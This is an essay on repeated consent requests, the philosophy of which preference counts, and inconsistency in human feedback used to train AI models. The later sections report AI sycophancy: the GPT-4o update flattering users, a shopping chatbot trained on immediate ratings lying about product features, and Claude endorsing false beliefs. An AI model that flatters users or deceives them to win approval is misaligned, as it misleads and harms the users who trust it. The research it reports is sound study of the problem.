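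Showing people that their answers conflict can reveal mistakes that a blind repeat would miss, but how many admit a mistake depends on how the tester presents the conflict. The method also relies on people recognising the earlier answer as theirs, and some annotators don't notice when researchers have swapped it for the opposite. It doesn't settle whether a revised answer should override the original.

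When an assistant points out that someone's answers conflict, it can at least do so fairly. It can show both answers without calling either a mistake, offer to leave things as they are, and ask about some answers that don't conflict. It should also raise contradictions regardless of which answer it prefers, because questioning only refusals is a form of pressure.

### Asking until the answer is yes

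Many apps and websites respond to a refusal by asking again later, and stop once the person agrees. Designers call this nagging, and it can produce a yes from someone who mostly wants to refuse. If a person has a probability *p* of agreeing each time, their chance of agreeing at least once in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Someone who agrees only a quarter of the time, because they are tired or press the wrong button, has a 58% chance of agreeing within three requests. At 5% per request, the chance passes one half at the fourteenth request.

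This assumes that each answer is independent of the last. A person with a firm objection may refuse every time, and another may give in because the requests annoy them. Once someone says yes, the software keeps that answer as its current setting, and any earlier refusals no longer have any effect.

*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), by the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz, suggests how much persistence can raise acceptance. They offered Americans a data protection plan of doubtful value. About 11% accepted when they could just take it or decline. In the most aggressive version, people who tried to decline saw more screens urging them to accept, and about 42% took the plan. But these screens also made people wait and ended with a confusingly worded question, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

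The economists Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth studied repetition more directly, in an experiment where people could change their real organ donor status. Asking people to reconsider increased the number of registered donors. Some of the new donors may first have been asked while hurrying to renew a driving licence, so their later yes could be more considered than their earlier no. Repeating a question after a refusal therefore isn't always manipulative, but it becomes a problem when the person asking wants a yes, asks again only after a no and gives no new reason to reconsider.

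European law already limits repeated requests for consent in some cases. Under the Digital Markets Act, the largest online platforms need a user's consent to combine personal data from different services. If the user refuses, they may ask again for the same purpose only once a year.

A similar limit for cookie banners is still under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed one in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, a website would have to wait at least six months after a refusal before asking again "for the same purpose". Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on 21 October 2026 to seek a four-month wait instead. That would allow up to three repeat requests a year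 rather than two.

Neither version is law. Rijo reported on 25 October that the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position and that talks with the Council could not begin until it did. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Earlier that month, Ströbele Romero (2026) wrote in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the camps in Parliament were still far apart.

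A waiting period would limit how often one website can ask, but a person who visits fifty websites could still face fifty banners. The law firm Taylor Wessing also notes that it is unclear how broadly regulators would interpret "the same purpose". If they read it narrowly, a website could slightly relabel its request and ask again at once.

The Commission's proposal would also bar a website from asking for consent again for the same purpose while a person's earlier consent remains valid. This would spare people pointless prompts, but it could stop the website from checking whether the earlier yes was considered. To undo an unconsidered yes, the person would have to find the settings and withdraw consent unprompted.

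### Requiring a second yes

Some laws require a person to repeat a request before anyone may act on it. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, lets doctors prescribe lethal drugs to adults whom they expect to die within six months. The patient must ask aloud twice, normally at least 15 days apart, and sign a written request in front of two witnesses. At the second spoken request, the doctor must offer the patient a chance to withdraw. Since 2020, patients likely to die before the waiting period ends have been exempt from it.

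The Oregon Health Authority reported that 607 people received prescriptions for lethal drugs in 2024. That year 376 people died from taking the drugs, including 43 who had received their prescriptions in earlier years. About two thirds of everyone who had received a prescription since 1997 had died this way. Many of the others died of their illness first, and some may have wanted the drugs mainly for reassurance. Even after three requests, a patient who receives a prescription still has to decide whether to use it.

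These figures start with the prescription, so they leave out patients who asked once and then dropped the idea, and they can't show how many people the repeated request stopped. An early survey of Oregon doctors by Linda Ganzini and colleagues, published in 2000, gives some idea of what happens before a prescription. The doctors described 165 patients who had asked for lethal drugs. Only 29 received a prescription, and some of the others died before they could complete the process.

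Many patients also changed their minds. Among those whose doctor had done something substantial for them, such as controlling their pain or referring them to a hospice, 46% did, compared with 15% of the rest. The doctors chose whom to help, and may have picked patients whose reasons for wanting to die were easiest to address, so the help may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference suggests that a waiting period does more good when someone uses it to deal with the reasons for the request. But a patient who has already thought for months may spend their last two weeks waiting to repeat the request.

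Oregon's rule and a nagging app both repeat a question, but with opposite effects on a person who wavers:

| Chance of saying yes each time | Asked once | Asked again after each no, up to three times in all | Must say yes twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 6% |
| 75% | 75% | 98% | 56% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Asking again after a no makes it more likely that the person will agree by mistake or from weariness, since a single yes settles the matter. When the question is repeated after a yes instead, the person gets more chances to stop, and a single no is enough. This will also block some people who really do want to go ahead, like the person in the third row who would approve three times out of four. That drawback is acceptable when the act is irreversible and waiting does little harm.

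An assistant that asks to delete a folder of photographs could therefore ask again the next day if the user says yes. If the user says no, it could drop the matter unless something relevant has changed. A user who approves everything would approve twice, as the last row shows, so the second request should ask which photographs to keep.

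## When a person's answers differ, which one should count?

An assistant that asks a question again can get conflicting answers. Suppose it asks a novelist called Ana, "May I permanently delete the nine early drafts of your novel?" She says yes at once. It checks again the next day, before deleting anything, and she says no. A week later it asks, "May I permanently remove everything except the final version of your novel?" and she says yes. Both wordings describe the same deletion. The assistant might want to know what Ana prefers, but it also needs to know what she has permitted, and the two can differ.

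### The answer given under better conditions

One view is that the answer Ana gave under the best conditions should count, much as Rawls set aside judgments people make when upset or frightened. Some philosophers and economists go further and count what a person would want under ideal conditions, which they may never reach. The philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes a person's actual preferences from the informed preferences they would have if they knew all the relevant information and made full use of it. In his example, a man with pneumonia asks for the wrong drug because he thinks it works best, but the man's informed preference is for the drug that would cure him.

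Information can also change people so much that their new wishes no longer suit their old lives. A fully informed Ana would know every draft by heart and have no use for the files. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed person would want their actual self to want. The informed Ana might well advise the actual Ana, who forgets the drafts, to keep them.

Harsanyi acknowledges that nobody can observe these ideal preferences, so in practice he relies on what people decide after careful thought. If a drug addict concludes on reflection that they would be better off without the drug, and seeks medical help, he takes that as their real preference even if they keep giving in. He also accepts a considered decision that they would be better off continuing. This seems to favour Ana's next-day no over her immediate yes, but she had a week to think before her last yes.

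Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that uses only choices people actually make. An analyst first discards any choice in which the person misperceived the options, perhaps because they weren't paying attention or had forgotten something important. For example, someone might choose one option after hearing both described, but the other when part of the description was in writing. If the room was too dark to read the written part, the analyst should go by the choice the person made after hearing both descriptions.

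Among the remaining choices, one option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose Ana hadn't read the first request, so the analyst discards her immediate yes. Her other two answers still conflict, so neither deleting nor keeping ranks above the other. But if she never chooses deletion when the assistant also offers to move the drafts to a spare drive, then moving ranks above deleting. The assistant then has a reason not to delete, even though it can't tell whether she prefers deleting to keeping.

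The ranking can't be circular. If moving ranked above deleting, deleting above keeping, and keeping above moving, Ana couldn't choose any of the three when all were available, but she has to end up with one.

Two of Ana's three answers were yes, but Bernheim and Rangel are wary of going by the majority. Anyone could change the majority by adding more wordings that tend to get a yes, and people might understand an unusual wording best. Asking Ana which answer should count doesn't solve the problem either, because her reply would be another choice, which she might make differently at another time. Someone would then have to decide which of those replies to trust, and the same problem would arise every time they asked her.

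### Is there a hidden preference to find?

Economists who try to work out what people would choose without errors often assume that the corrected choices would be consistent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this treats a person as a perfect reasoner trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no evidence that such a reasoner exists. In one experiment they discuss, students who were given a coffee mug they could sell valued it at a median of $7.12, while those choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. It seems irrational for the mug's value to depend on whether a student already has it, but we can't tell from this whether the sellers' price was too high or the choosers' too low.

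They also imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently. Even with unlimited attention, information, reasoning ability and self-control, he might have no answer to how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If so, taking whichever is at the front is not an error of reasoning.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what someone like Joe prefers without imagining a perfect reasoner inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, we can reasonably conclude that he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out in their response, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), that regret depends on circumstances too. Joe may regret the cake when he sees his waistline in the mirror. But if he were hungry in the cafeteria and had too little money for cake, he might regret having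 to settle for fruit. Asking Joe which of these moments shows his real self doesn't help, since his answer could also depend on where he is.

Hausman's approach is more convincing when the evidence points the same way in every setting. If Joe regretted his binges even when hungry and standing in front of the cake, it would be hard to deny that he preferred fruit. The critique is also weak when someone has plainly misunderstood. Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than they need to for identical energy have probably made a mistake. If Ana thought the drafts were exact copies of the final version, her yes was based on an error, whether or not she has a settled preference about drafts. Bernheim and Rangel's rule works either way, because it lets the analyst discard a yes based on an error without assuming that Ana's remaining choices will agree.

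### The desire a person endorses

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a different way to decide which desire is a person's own. In a 1971 paper, he pointed out that people have desires about their desires. He described two addicts who both crave a drug, one who wants to be free of the craving and one who is glad to have it. When the first takes the drug, they act on a desire they don't want to be moved by. Suppose Ana says no because she can't bear to part with the drafts, but wishes this attachment didn't control her. On Frankfurt's view, the desire to let them go is more her own, even if she expressed it in a quick yes.

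Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still a desire, so it isn't clear why it should have more authority than the first. Ana may want to be less attached to old files only because she watched a programme about decluttering last night. Frankfurt accepted that people can form such desires without serious thought. He later put more weight on being wholehearted, but a person can be wholehearted about something they have never questioned.

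This means that if an assistant asks Ana whether she endorses her answer, it still can't tell whether she weighed the question, because she might endorse the answer as unthinkingly as she gave it. This doesn't refute Frankfurt, who wanted to explain what makes a desire a person's own, not how carefully they had thought about it.

### What makes consent valid

An assistant can find out whether it may delete the drafts without settling what Ana really wants. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp say that a person authorises something autonomously if they act intentionally, understand what they are authorising, and are free from control by others. An act is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control are matters of degree, and each need only be substantial. Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this kind of consent from the kind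 that merely satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on a hospital form.

People who click yes to dismiss a deletion prompt they haven't read don't understand what they are authorising. A log will record their consent, but by this standard they haven't authorised the deletion. It is different if someone says, "Clear out whatever you think I don't need." They don't know which files will go, but they have knowingly left that decision to the assistant.

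A startled yes can be valid if the person still understands what they are agreeing to, for example that their drafts will be gone for good. If they are too flustered to take that in, their consent is invalid. It is also invalid if the assistant caused the scare to get a yes, because that is manipulation.

Social pressure is harder to judge. The students who handed their phones to an experimenter probably knew what they were doing. Faden and Beauchamp hold that an influence controls a person to the extent that the person can't resist it. Few of the students refused, even though the momentary embarrassment of refusing sounds easy to resist.

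A yes can be valid without being considered, because weighing the request is not one of the three conditions. If Ana reads the request, understands it and agrees on a whim, she has still given permission. Careful thought does not make a yes valid if the request misdescribes what will happen.

### Quick decisions and later regret

A quick answer can meet all three conditions. Someone choking in a restaurant who nods when a stranger offers help has consented in under a second. Ana may have decided about the drafts months ago. Habits can also be a reasonable guide to what people want. Harsanyi argues that they mostly benefit us, because we tend to repeat what has worked. They mislead us when a new situation only looks like an old one, as when a dangerous request appears in a familiar box.

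Taking longer to answer doesn't guarantee understanding. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) had people fill in tables describing pairs of gambles. Tables with errors took 65 seconds on average, compared with 45 for correct ones, so the people who misunderstood the gambles were apparently not just rushing.

Later regret doesn't by itself cancel consent. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation knowing that one patient in a hundred loses some hearing, and turns out to be that one. The patient may bitterly regret agreeing, but the surgeon still had permission. If later regret could cancel consent, nobody could know whether they had permission to act.

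However, regret can reveal that consent was never valid. Ana might say, "I'd never have agreed if I'd known my editor's notes were in there." If the notes mattered and the request didn't mention them, she didn't understand what she was authorising, whether or not she later found out about them.

Ana's no the next day works differently because the drafts still exist. People can normally withdraw permission until someone acts on it, so the assistant should no longer delete the drafts, even if nothing was wrong with her earlier yes. If the assistant had deleted them on the first day, after a yes that Ana understood, her later change of mind would not make the deletion wrong.

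Ana's yes to the reworded request can then give permission again. Her most recent valid answer usually decides whether she consents, even if her preferences remain unranked. But an assistant that rewords its request until she agrees is trying to control her answer, so it can't rely on this rule. A refusal doesn't have to meet the same conditions as a yes. Ana can say no without reading the request, because the assistant has no permission until she gives it.

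### When caution becomes paternalism

An assistant that doubts Ana's yes can tell her about the editor's notes and ask whether she still wants to go ahead. John Stuart Mill defended a similar approach in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that if someone is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, since they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn them and let them decide.

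Philosophers often call interference soft paternalism when it stops people only from doing what they haven't really chosen to do. Hard paternalism overrides an informed and voluntary choice for the person's own good. If Ana knows about the notes, is under no pressure and still says yes, the assistant can't justify overriding her as soft paternalism. Rejecting her answer because she hasn't thought for long enough would replace her judgment about how much thought her own drafts deserve with its own. Oregon's waiting period for lethal drugs overrides the same kind of judgment in patients who made up their minds long ago, and its defenders have to argue that the stakes justify it.

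An assistant could also override people less openly, for example by making "Keep" a large green button and hiding "Delete" in a menu. Hausman and Brynn Welch, whose views Infante and colleagues discuss, argue that, unlike giving people reasons, using their psychological weaknesses in this way reduces their control over their own choices, even if it benefits them.

Anyone who wants to correct other people's choices also needs a reliable way to identify the bad ones. Bernheim and colleagues call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, knew the person's goals and could pursue them perfectly would choose differently. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, they compared three ways of finding such choices: checking whether people understood the options, asking how confident they were, and looking for the same pattern of choices in similar tasks that had a right answer.

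In one set of tasks, people chose between a sure sum and a chance of winning $30. The gamble was worth on average a dollar more than the sure sum in half the tasks and a dollar less in the other half, but people took the sure sum 74% of the time. In the matching tasks, both options were sure sums, so one was always better, and at least one of the sums was written as a calculation.

The three methods gave different answers about whether this caution was a mistake. People who described the options correctly took the sure sum slightly more often than those who made errors (75% against 67%), so misunderstanding didn't explain the caution. The matching tasks suggested that the caution was a mistake, but the confidence ratings suggested that people erred by not being cautious enough.

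Neither of these last two methods worked well. People often reported low confidence because they were unsure how the gamble would turn out, or because they liked both options about equally. The similarity between the two kinds of task shrank sharply among people who realised that the matching tasks involved no risk. Checking understanding was more reliable, but it missed a substantial share of the clearly wrong choices in the matching tasks. So an assistant would do better to check whether Ana knows what is in the drafts than to ask how sure she feels, though she could pass the check and still make a mistake.

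Bernheim and colleagues think that overruling a free choice requires a high standard of proof. They also doubt that anyone could prove a person's goals wrong if the person knows all the consequences. Someone who fully understands what sugary drinks do to their health may still think the pleasure is worth it.

People also differ in whether they want correction. Herweg and colleagues offered to let rules of rational choice decide for people. Of the participants they could classify, 52% knowingly broke at least one rule and stood by it, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 24% never broke one. Correcting everyone would therefore have overruled many people who meant what they chose. But these were choices between lotteries, and people may want more protection when they could lose years of work.

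Participants who handed a choice to a rule agreed to this in advance, which is quite different from being overruled unasked. An assistant could offer a similar arrangement by letting Ana tell it to hold every permanent deletion for a day. It would then be following her own instruction when it enforced the delay. But she might later insist on deleting something immediately, and the assistant would again have two conflicting answers from her. It should therefore ask her at the start whether she wants to be able to lift the delay.

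## Do the answers used to train AI models express settled preferences?

When Ana answers the same question differently on two days, her assistant can detect the inconsistency. A company training an AI model usually doesn't find such inconsistencies, because annotators seldom judge the same responses twice. The reward model is trained on each answer as if the annotator would have given it on any day, however the question was worded.

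Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs that this assumption fails. Besides re-asking and rewording questions, they propose swapping the order of the responses and checking whether an annotator's answers to different items about the same value are consistent. Few public datasets allow such checks, so they used two that nearly do.

### The same reply, different scores

The first dataset, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), comes from 1,500 people who chatted with AI models about topics they chose. Each person's opening message got up to four replies from different models. They rated each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the model they had rated highest, which then gave two replies to each further message.

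Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same reply, from the same model, to the same message. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers classed the greeting as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference that would explain the scores. They classed the role-model answer as a constructed preference because a person could find it balanced one time and evasive the next. Of the 44 cases, they classed 25 (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Four looked like careless reading or confusion about the task, and one looked like a real view that was still forming.

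A case counted only if the scores differed, so the 57% doesn't measure the share of annotators who had no view, or of ratings given without one. The researchers also sorted the cases largely by what the messages were about. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes, mostly because they reasoned that nobody has preferences about greetings.

Some of the 44 may be identical replies that a model gave to one message and the annotator saw together. People wrote their own messages, so the same message and reply would seldom recur in a later conversation. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which could mean that the annotator rated one copy and left the other slider in the middle. This explanation fits the greeting less well, since nobody saw three replies from one model at once.

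Ghafouri and colleagues also report a broader figure for this dataset. Of 683 pairs of ratings that their software matched as near-duplicates, 136 (20%) differed by at least 15 points. However, in 70 of those 136 pairs, the replies weren't identical, so the annotator may just have liked one better.

### Similar requests, different scores

The second dataset comes from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*. They had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI model was, from 0 to 100. No request appeared twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find requests with similar meanings. It found seven pairs, and one researcher judged that three of those pairs were the same request in different words.

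Across these three pairs, annotators rated both requests 281 times. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

Whether the 16.7% shows inconsistency depends on whether the paired requests were equivalent. In one pair, the first request asked which degrees senior executives at Goldman Sachs commonly hold, and the second asked where its chief executive went to college and what they studied. Someone who cares about privacy could reasonably find the second more intrusive, although only 5% of annotators gave the two very different scores. Most of the large gaps came from the other two pairs, which were about technical subjects. In one of these, the average score was 15 points lower for one request than for the other, so the annotators may have noticed a difference that the researcher didn't. Li and colleagues had also used an AI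 model to write 11 versions of each original request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, so two similar requests may have been written to differ in how harmful they were.

### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. Nobody had rated the same request twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency across similar requests instead. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the ratings were as scattered within a theme as they were in general. Most people scored below 1, so their ratings varied less within a theme.

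This measure can penalise careful people. Suppose a theme contains two mild requests and two dangerous ones. Someone who rates them 10, 15, 85 and 90 has distinguished the mild requests from the dangerous ones, but can score as less consistent than someone who rates all four at about 80.

To test the effect on verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, excluding the less consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and excluding the more consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure of 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

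Even the 11.3% may not be entirely due to inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, where splitting the annotators at random could easily change the verdict.

The more consistent half of annotators also rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Random errors should cancel out over many annotators, but a difference in one direction does not. The difference doesn't show which half was right, though. A company that dropped the less consistent annotators would get a stricter model, and it would need a reason to think that those annotators were mistaken and not just more lenient. It also couldn't easily screen them out in advance, since age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

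### Could developers treat it as noise?

The most serious objection that Ghafouri and colleagues consider is that developers already have statistical tools for handling unreliable annotators and ambiguous items. They agree that if someone picks one response in 75% of contexts, a developer can reasonably train on that as a weak preference. But they argue that a single noise model would miss differences that call for different remedies. A developer should discard an answer that reflects no view, and may need to ask a better question if the answer depends on the wording. This reply is good in principle, but the developer has to tell the two cases apart in practice, and the researchers did so by judging what each message was about.

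A simpler explanation for the inconsistencies is that annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies also appear among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with content and wording. But passing a check shows only that someone was attentive at that moment, so lapses in attention could still explain some inconsistencies.

The researchers respond to two possible objections, that checking is too expensive and that human ratings matter less now that models learn more from tasks with checkable answers. They calculate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also point out that human judgments still shape what developers count as safe or helpful. More importantly, they concede that nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent answers produces better models.

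A newer experiment suggests that the ratings reflect some lasting preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the PRISM ratings and invited 530 of the original participants back two years later. The participants talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the two trained on the ratings to an otherwise similar model without that training, which would be hard to explain if the ratings had been mostly noise. However, the trained models also wrote longer replies, so participants may have preferred them partly for their length.

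One of the two models had adapted to each participant's own earlier ratings, while the other had learned from everyone's pooled ratings. The personalized model did only slightly better. Perhaps people want much the same things from an AI model, or perhaps each person's ratings were too few and too noisy to show how that person differed from others. Either way, the pooled ratings seem informative, but any particular rating may not be.

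### Choice blindness

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to swap in the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

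Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public dataset that Anthropic had released for RLHF. After some choices, a new page displayed one response, told them they had selected it, and asked why. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

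One participant chose a response explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. The next page instead showed a response claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

These results don't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The software recorded each choice before making the swap, so a reward model trained on the data would have learned from what the person actually picked. Since only one response was on the screen, people could notice the swap only by remembering what they had read. Someone can have a good reason for preferring one paragraph to another and be unable to recognise either a moment later. In 34.5% of the swaps, people didn't report a problem but gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they apparently remembered something of it. Only 21% gave reasons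 that clearly came from the wrong response, and most of the others were too vague to trace. AI models sorted the reasons, and Wu checked their work.

The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Many of the pairs may have been too close for anyone to have a firm preference.

Choice blindness is a bigger problem for confrontations, because annotators may defend an answer they never gave. Being told what they chose may also change what they want. In a later experiment with faces, people who had been tricked about their choice tended to keep the false preference when they chose again.

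Using AI models as judges doesn't reliably avoid these problems. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had picked the response they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead reported a model's choice correctly and urged it to reconsider, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

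If many annotators do choose arbitrarily, some of the labels will be wrong. The gap between a reward model's scores for two responses usually represents how likely an annotator is to pick one over the other:

Chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Suppose 90% of annotators prefer A, but some labels are then flipped at random, so that A's wins count for B and the reverse:

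| Labels flipped | Recorded picks of A | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap halves when about 19% of the labels are wrong. But A keeps the higher score until half the labels are wrong, so checking only which response scores higher would hardly reveal the smaller gap.

Wu found this pattern in a simulation, separate from the swap experiment, that used 160,800 comparisons and two small reward models. The average gap halved at 16.3% wrong labels for the smaller model and at 32.6% for the larger one. With 10% wrong, the smaller model's accuracy at predicting annotators' choices fell by just 0.9 percentage points. These percentages don't include the errors already in the dataset. Larger reward models may tolerate more wrong labels.

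The scores depended more on response length as more labels were flipped, with the correlation between the two rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped. Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels flipped, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the picks no better than random ones. The damaged model's own scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen what looked like steady improvement.

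Errors on close pairs did the most harm. The reward models learned almost nothing when Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, but flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of their learning intact. Annotators are also most likely to choose arbitrarily on close pairs. But this test was harsher than real guessing, because a person who guesses gets about half the pairs right, while Wu made all the flipped labels wrong.

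### Approval now and regret later

An annotator can weigh a response carefully, give it the same score every time, and still later regret approving it. This can happen whenever they rate the response before seeing what it leads to.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term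 feedback".

The clicks were only one cause. OpenAI had made several changes at once, and thinks that together they weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. We also don't know that users clicked without thinking. Many people enjoy praise and may have meant every thumbs-up, but liking a reply doesn't mean it was good for them.

The PRISM-X experiment supports the same conclusion under more controlled conditions. Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's ratings made models more flattering and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations, but the experiment couldn't show how they would feel about them after months of use.

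Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether later feedback would produce a better model. They trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after a conversation. They trained another on hindsight ratings, given after the evaluator had also seen a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the television the customer bought had the resolution they needed. The evaluators in training were AI models playing customers, but 200 real people then tried the finished chatbots. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirements they had been given:

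| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. The researchers explain that an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, and the chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had a feature that neither had. Such a lie doesn't improve the rating if the customer gives it after discovering the truth.

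Thinking for longer before the first rating wouldn't have helped these customers much, because the chatbot was their only source of information about the product. A good outcome was also easy to define, since the television either met the requirement or didn't. Advice about a marriage or a career is much harder to simulate.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations of that more personal kind. They used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the user might be forming false beliefs, or handing over moral judgments or personal decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and found that those with moderate or severe signs got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

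Users gave lower ratings than average when they had apparently already acted against their own values. In about 50 cases from the main sample, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The lower ratings may reflect approval turning into regret, but they also partly result from how the cases were identified. The software often recognised such cases because the user expressed regret, and people who say they regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

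High approval could also reflect a settled wish to be told what to do, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. They had no ratings of alternative replies, so they couldn't check whether the same users would have preferred Claude to ask for their own views.

Researchers tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, would encourage Claude to take over users' judgment, as users' clicks seemed to. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit this behaviour and had the reward model choose among up to 32 replies to each. The chosen replies took over the user's judgment about as often as replies picked at random, so this reward model neither encouraged nor discouraged the behaviour.

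Asking for a rating later doesn't help if the person has learned nothing in the meantime. When users had adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, their conversations still got more approval than average. Some had already lost money or damaged a relationship because of the belief, and most of them still held it.

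## Can response times improve learning from human feedback?

Developers usually keep only an annotator's choice between two AI responses, although their software could easily record how long the choice took as well. Several research groups have proposed using this time to estimate how strongly the annotator prefers the chosen response. Their methods work well in simulations, where fast answers come from strong preferences, but real annotators also answer fast when they aren't paying attention.

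### What a choice leaves out

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, is the usual formula for relating annotators' choices to the gap between the scores, or rewards, that a reward model gives two responses. Under this model, annotators choose a response whose reward is 1 higher than the other's 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 3 higher 95% of the time.

In the drift-diffusion model, the chance of picking A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2*bv*)), where *b* is the threshold and *v* is the strength of the preference for A, which is negative if the person prefers B. Bradley–Terry is the same formula with the difference in reward in place of 2*bv*. Bradley–Terry is therefore the drift-diffusion model with time ignored, and its difference in reward mixes strength of preference (*v*) with caution (*b*).

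Response times help to separate the two. If each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1, the mean choice is 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the chance of picking A, and this works out as tanh(*bv*). The mean time is (*b*/*v*) tanh(*bv*), so dividing the first by the second cancels the tanh:

Mean choice / mean time = *v*/*b*

For a fixed threshold, this ratio doubles when the strength of preference doubles. Choices alone don't behave that way, because they level off near 100%. With a threshold of 1, the results are:

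| Strength of preference (*v*) | Picks A | Mean choice | Mean time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.96 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |

A developer might need a couple of hundred choices to tell a strength of 2 from a strength of 4, because a person with either strength picks A nearly every time. But the person with a strength of 4 takes only about half as long to choose.

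### A mild majority and a strong minority

Differences in strength matter most when annotators disagree. Suppose that 70% of annotators mildly prefer response A and 30% strongly prefer B, and that everyone has a threshold of 1:

| Annotators | Share | Strength of preference for A | Picks A | Mean time |
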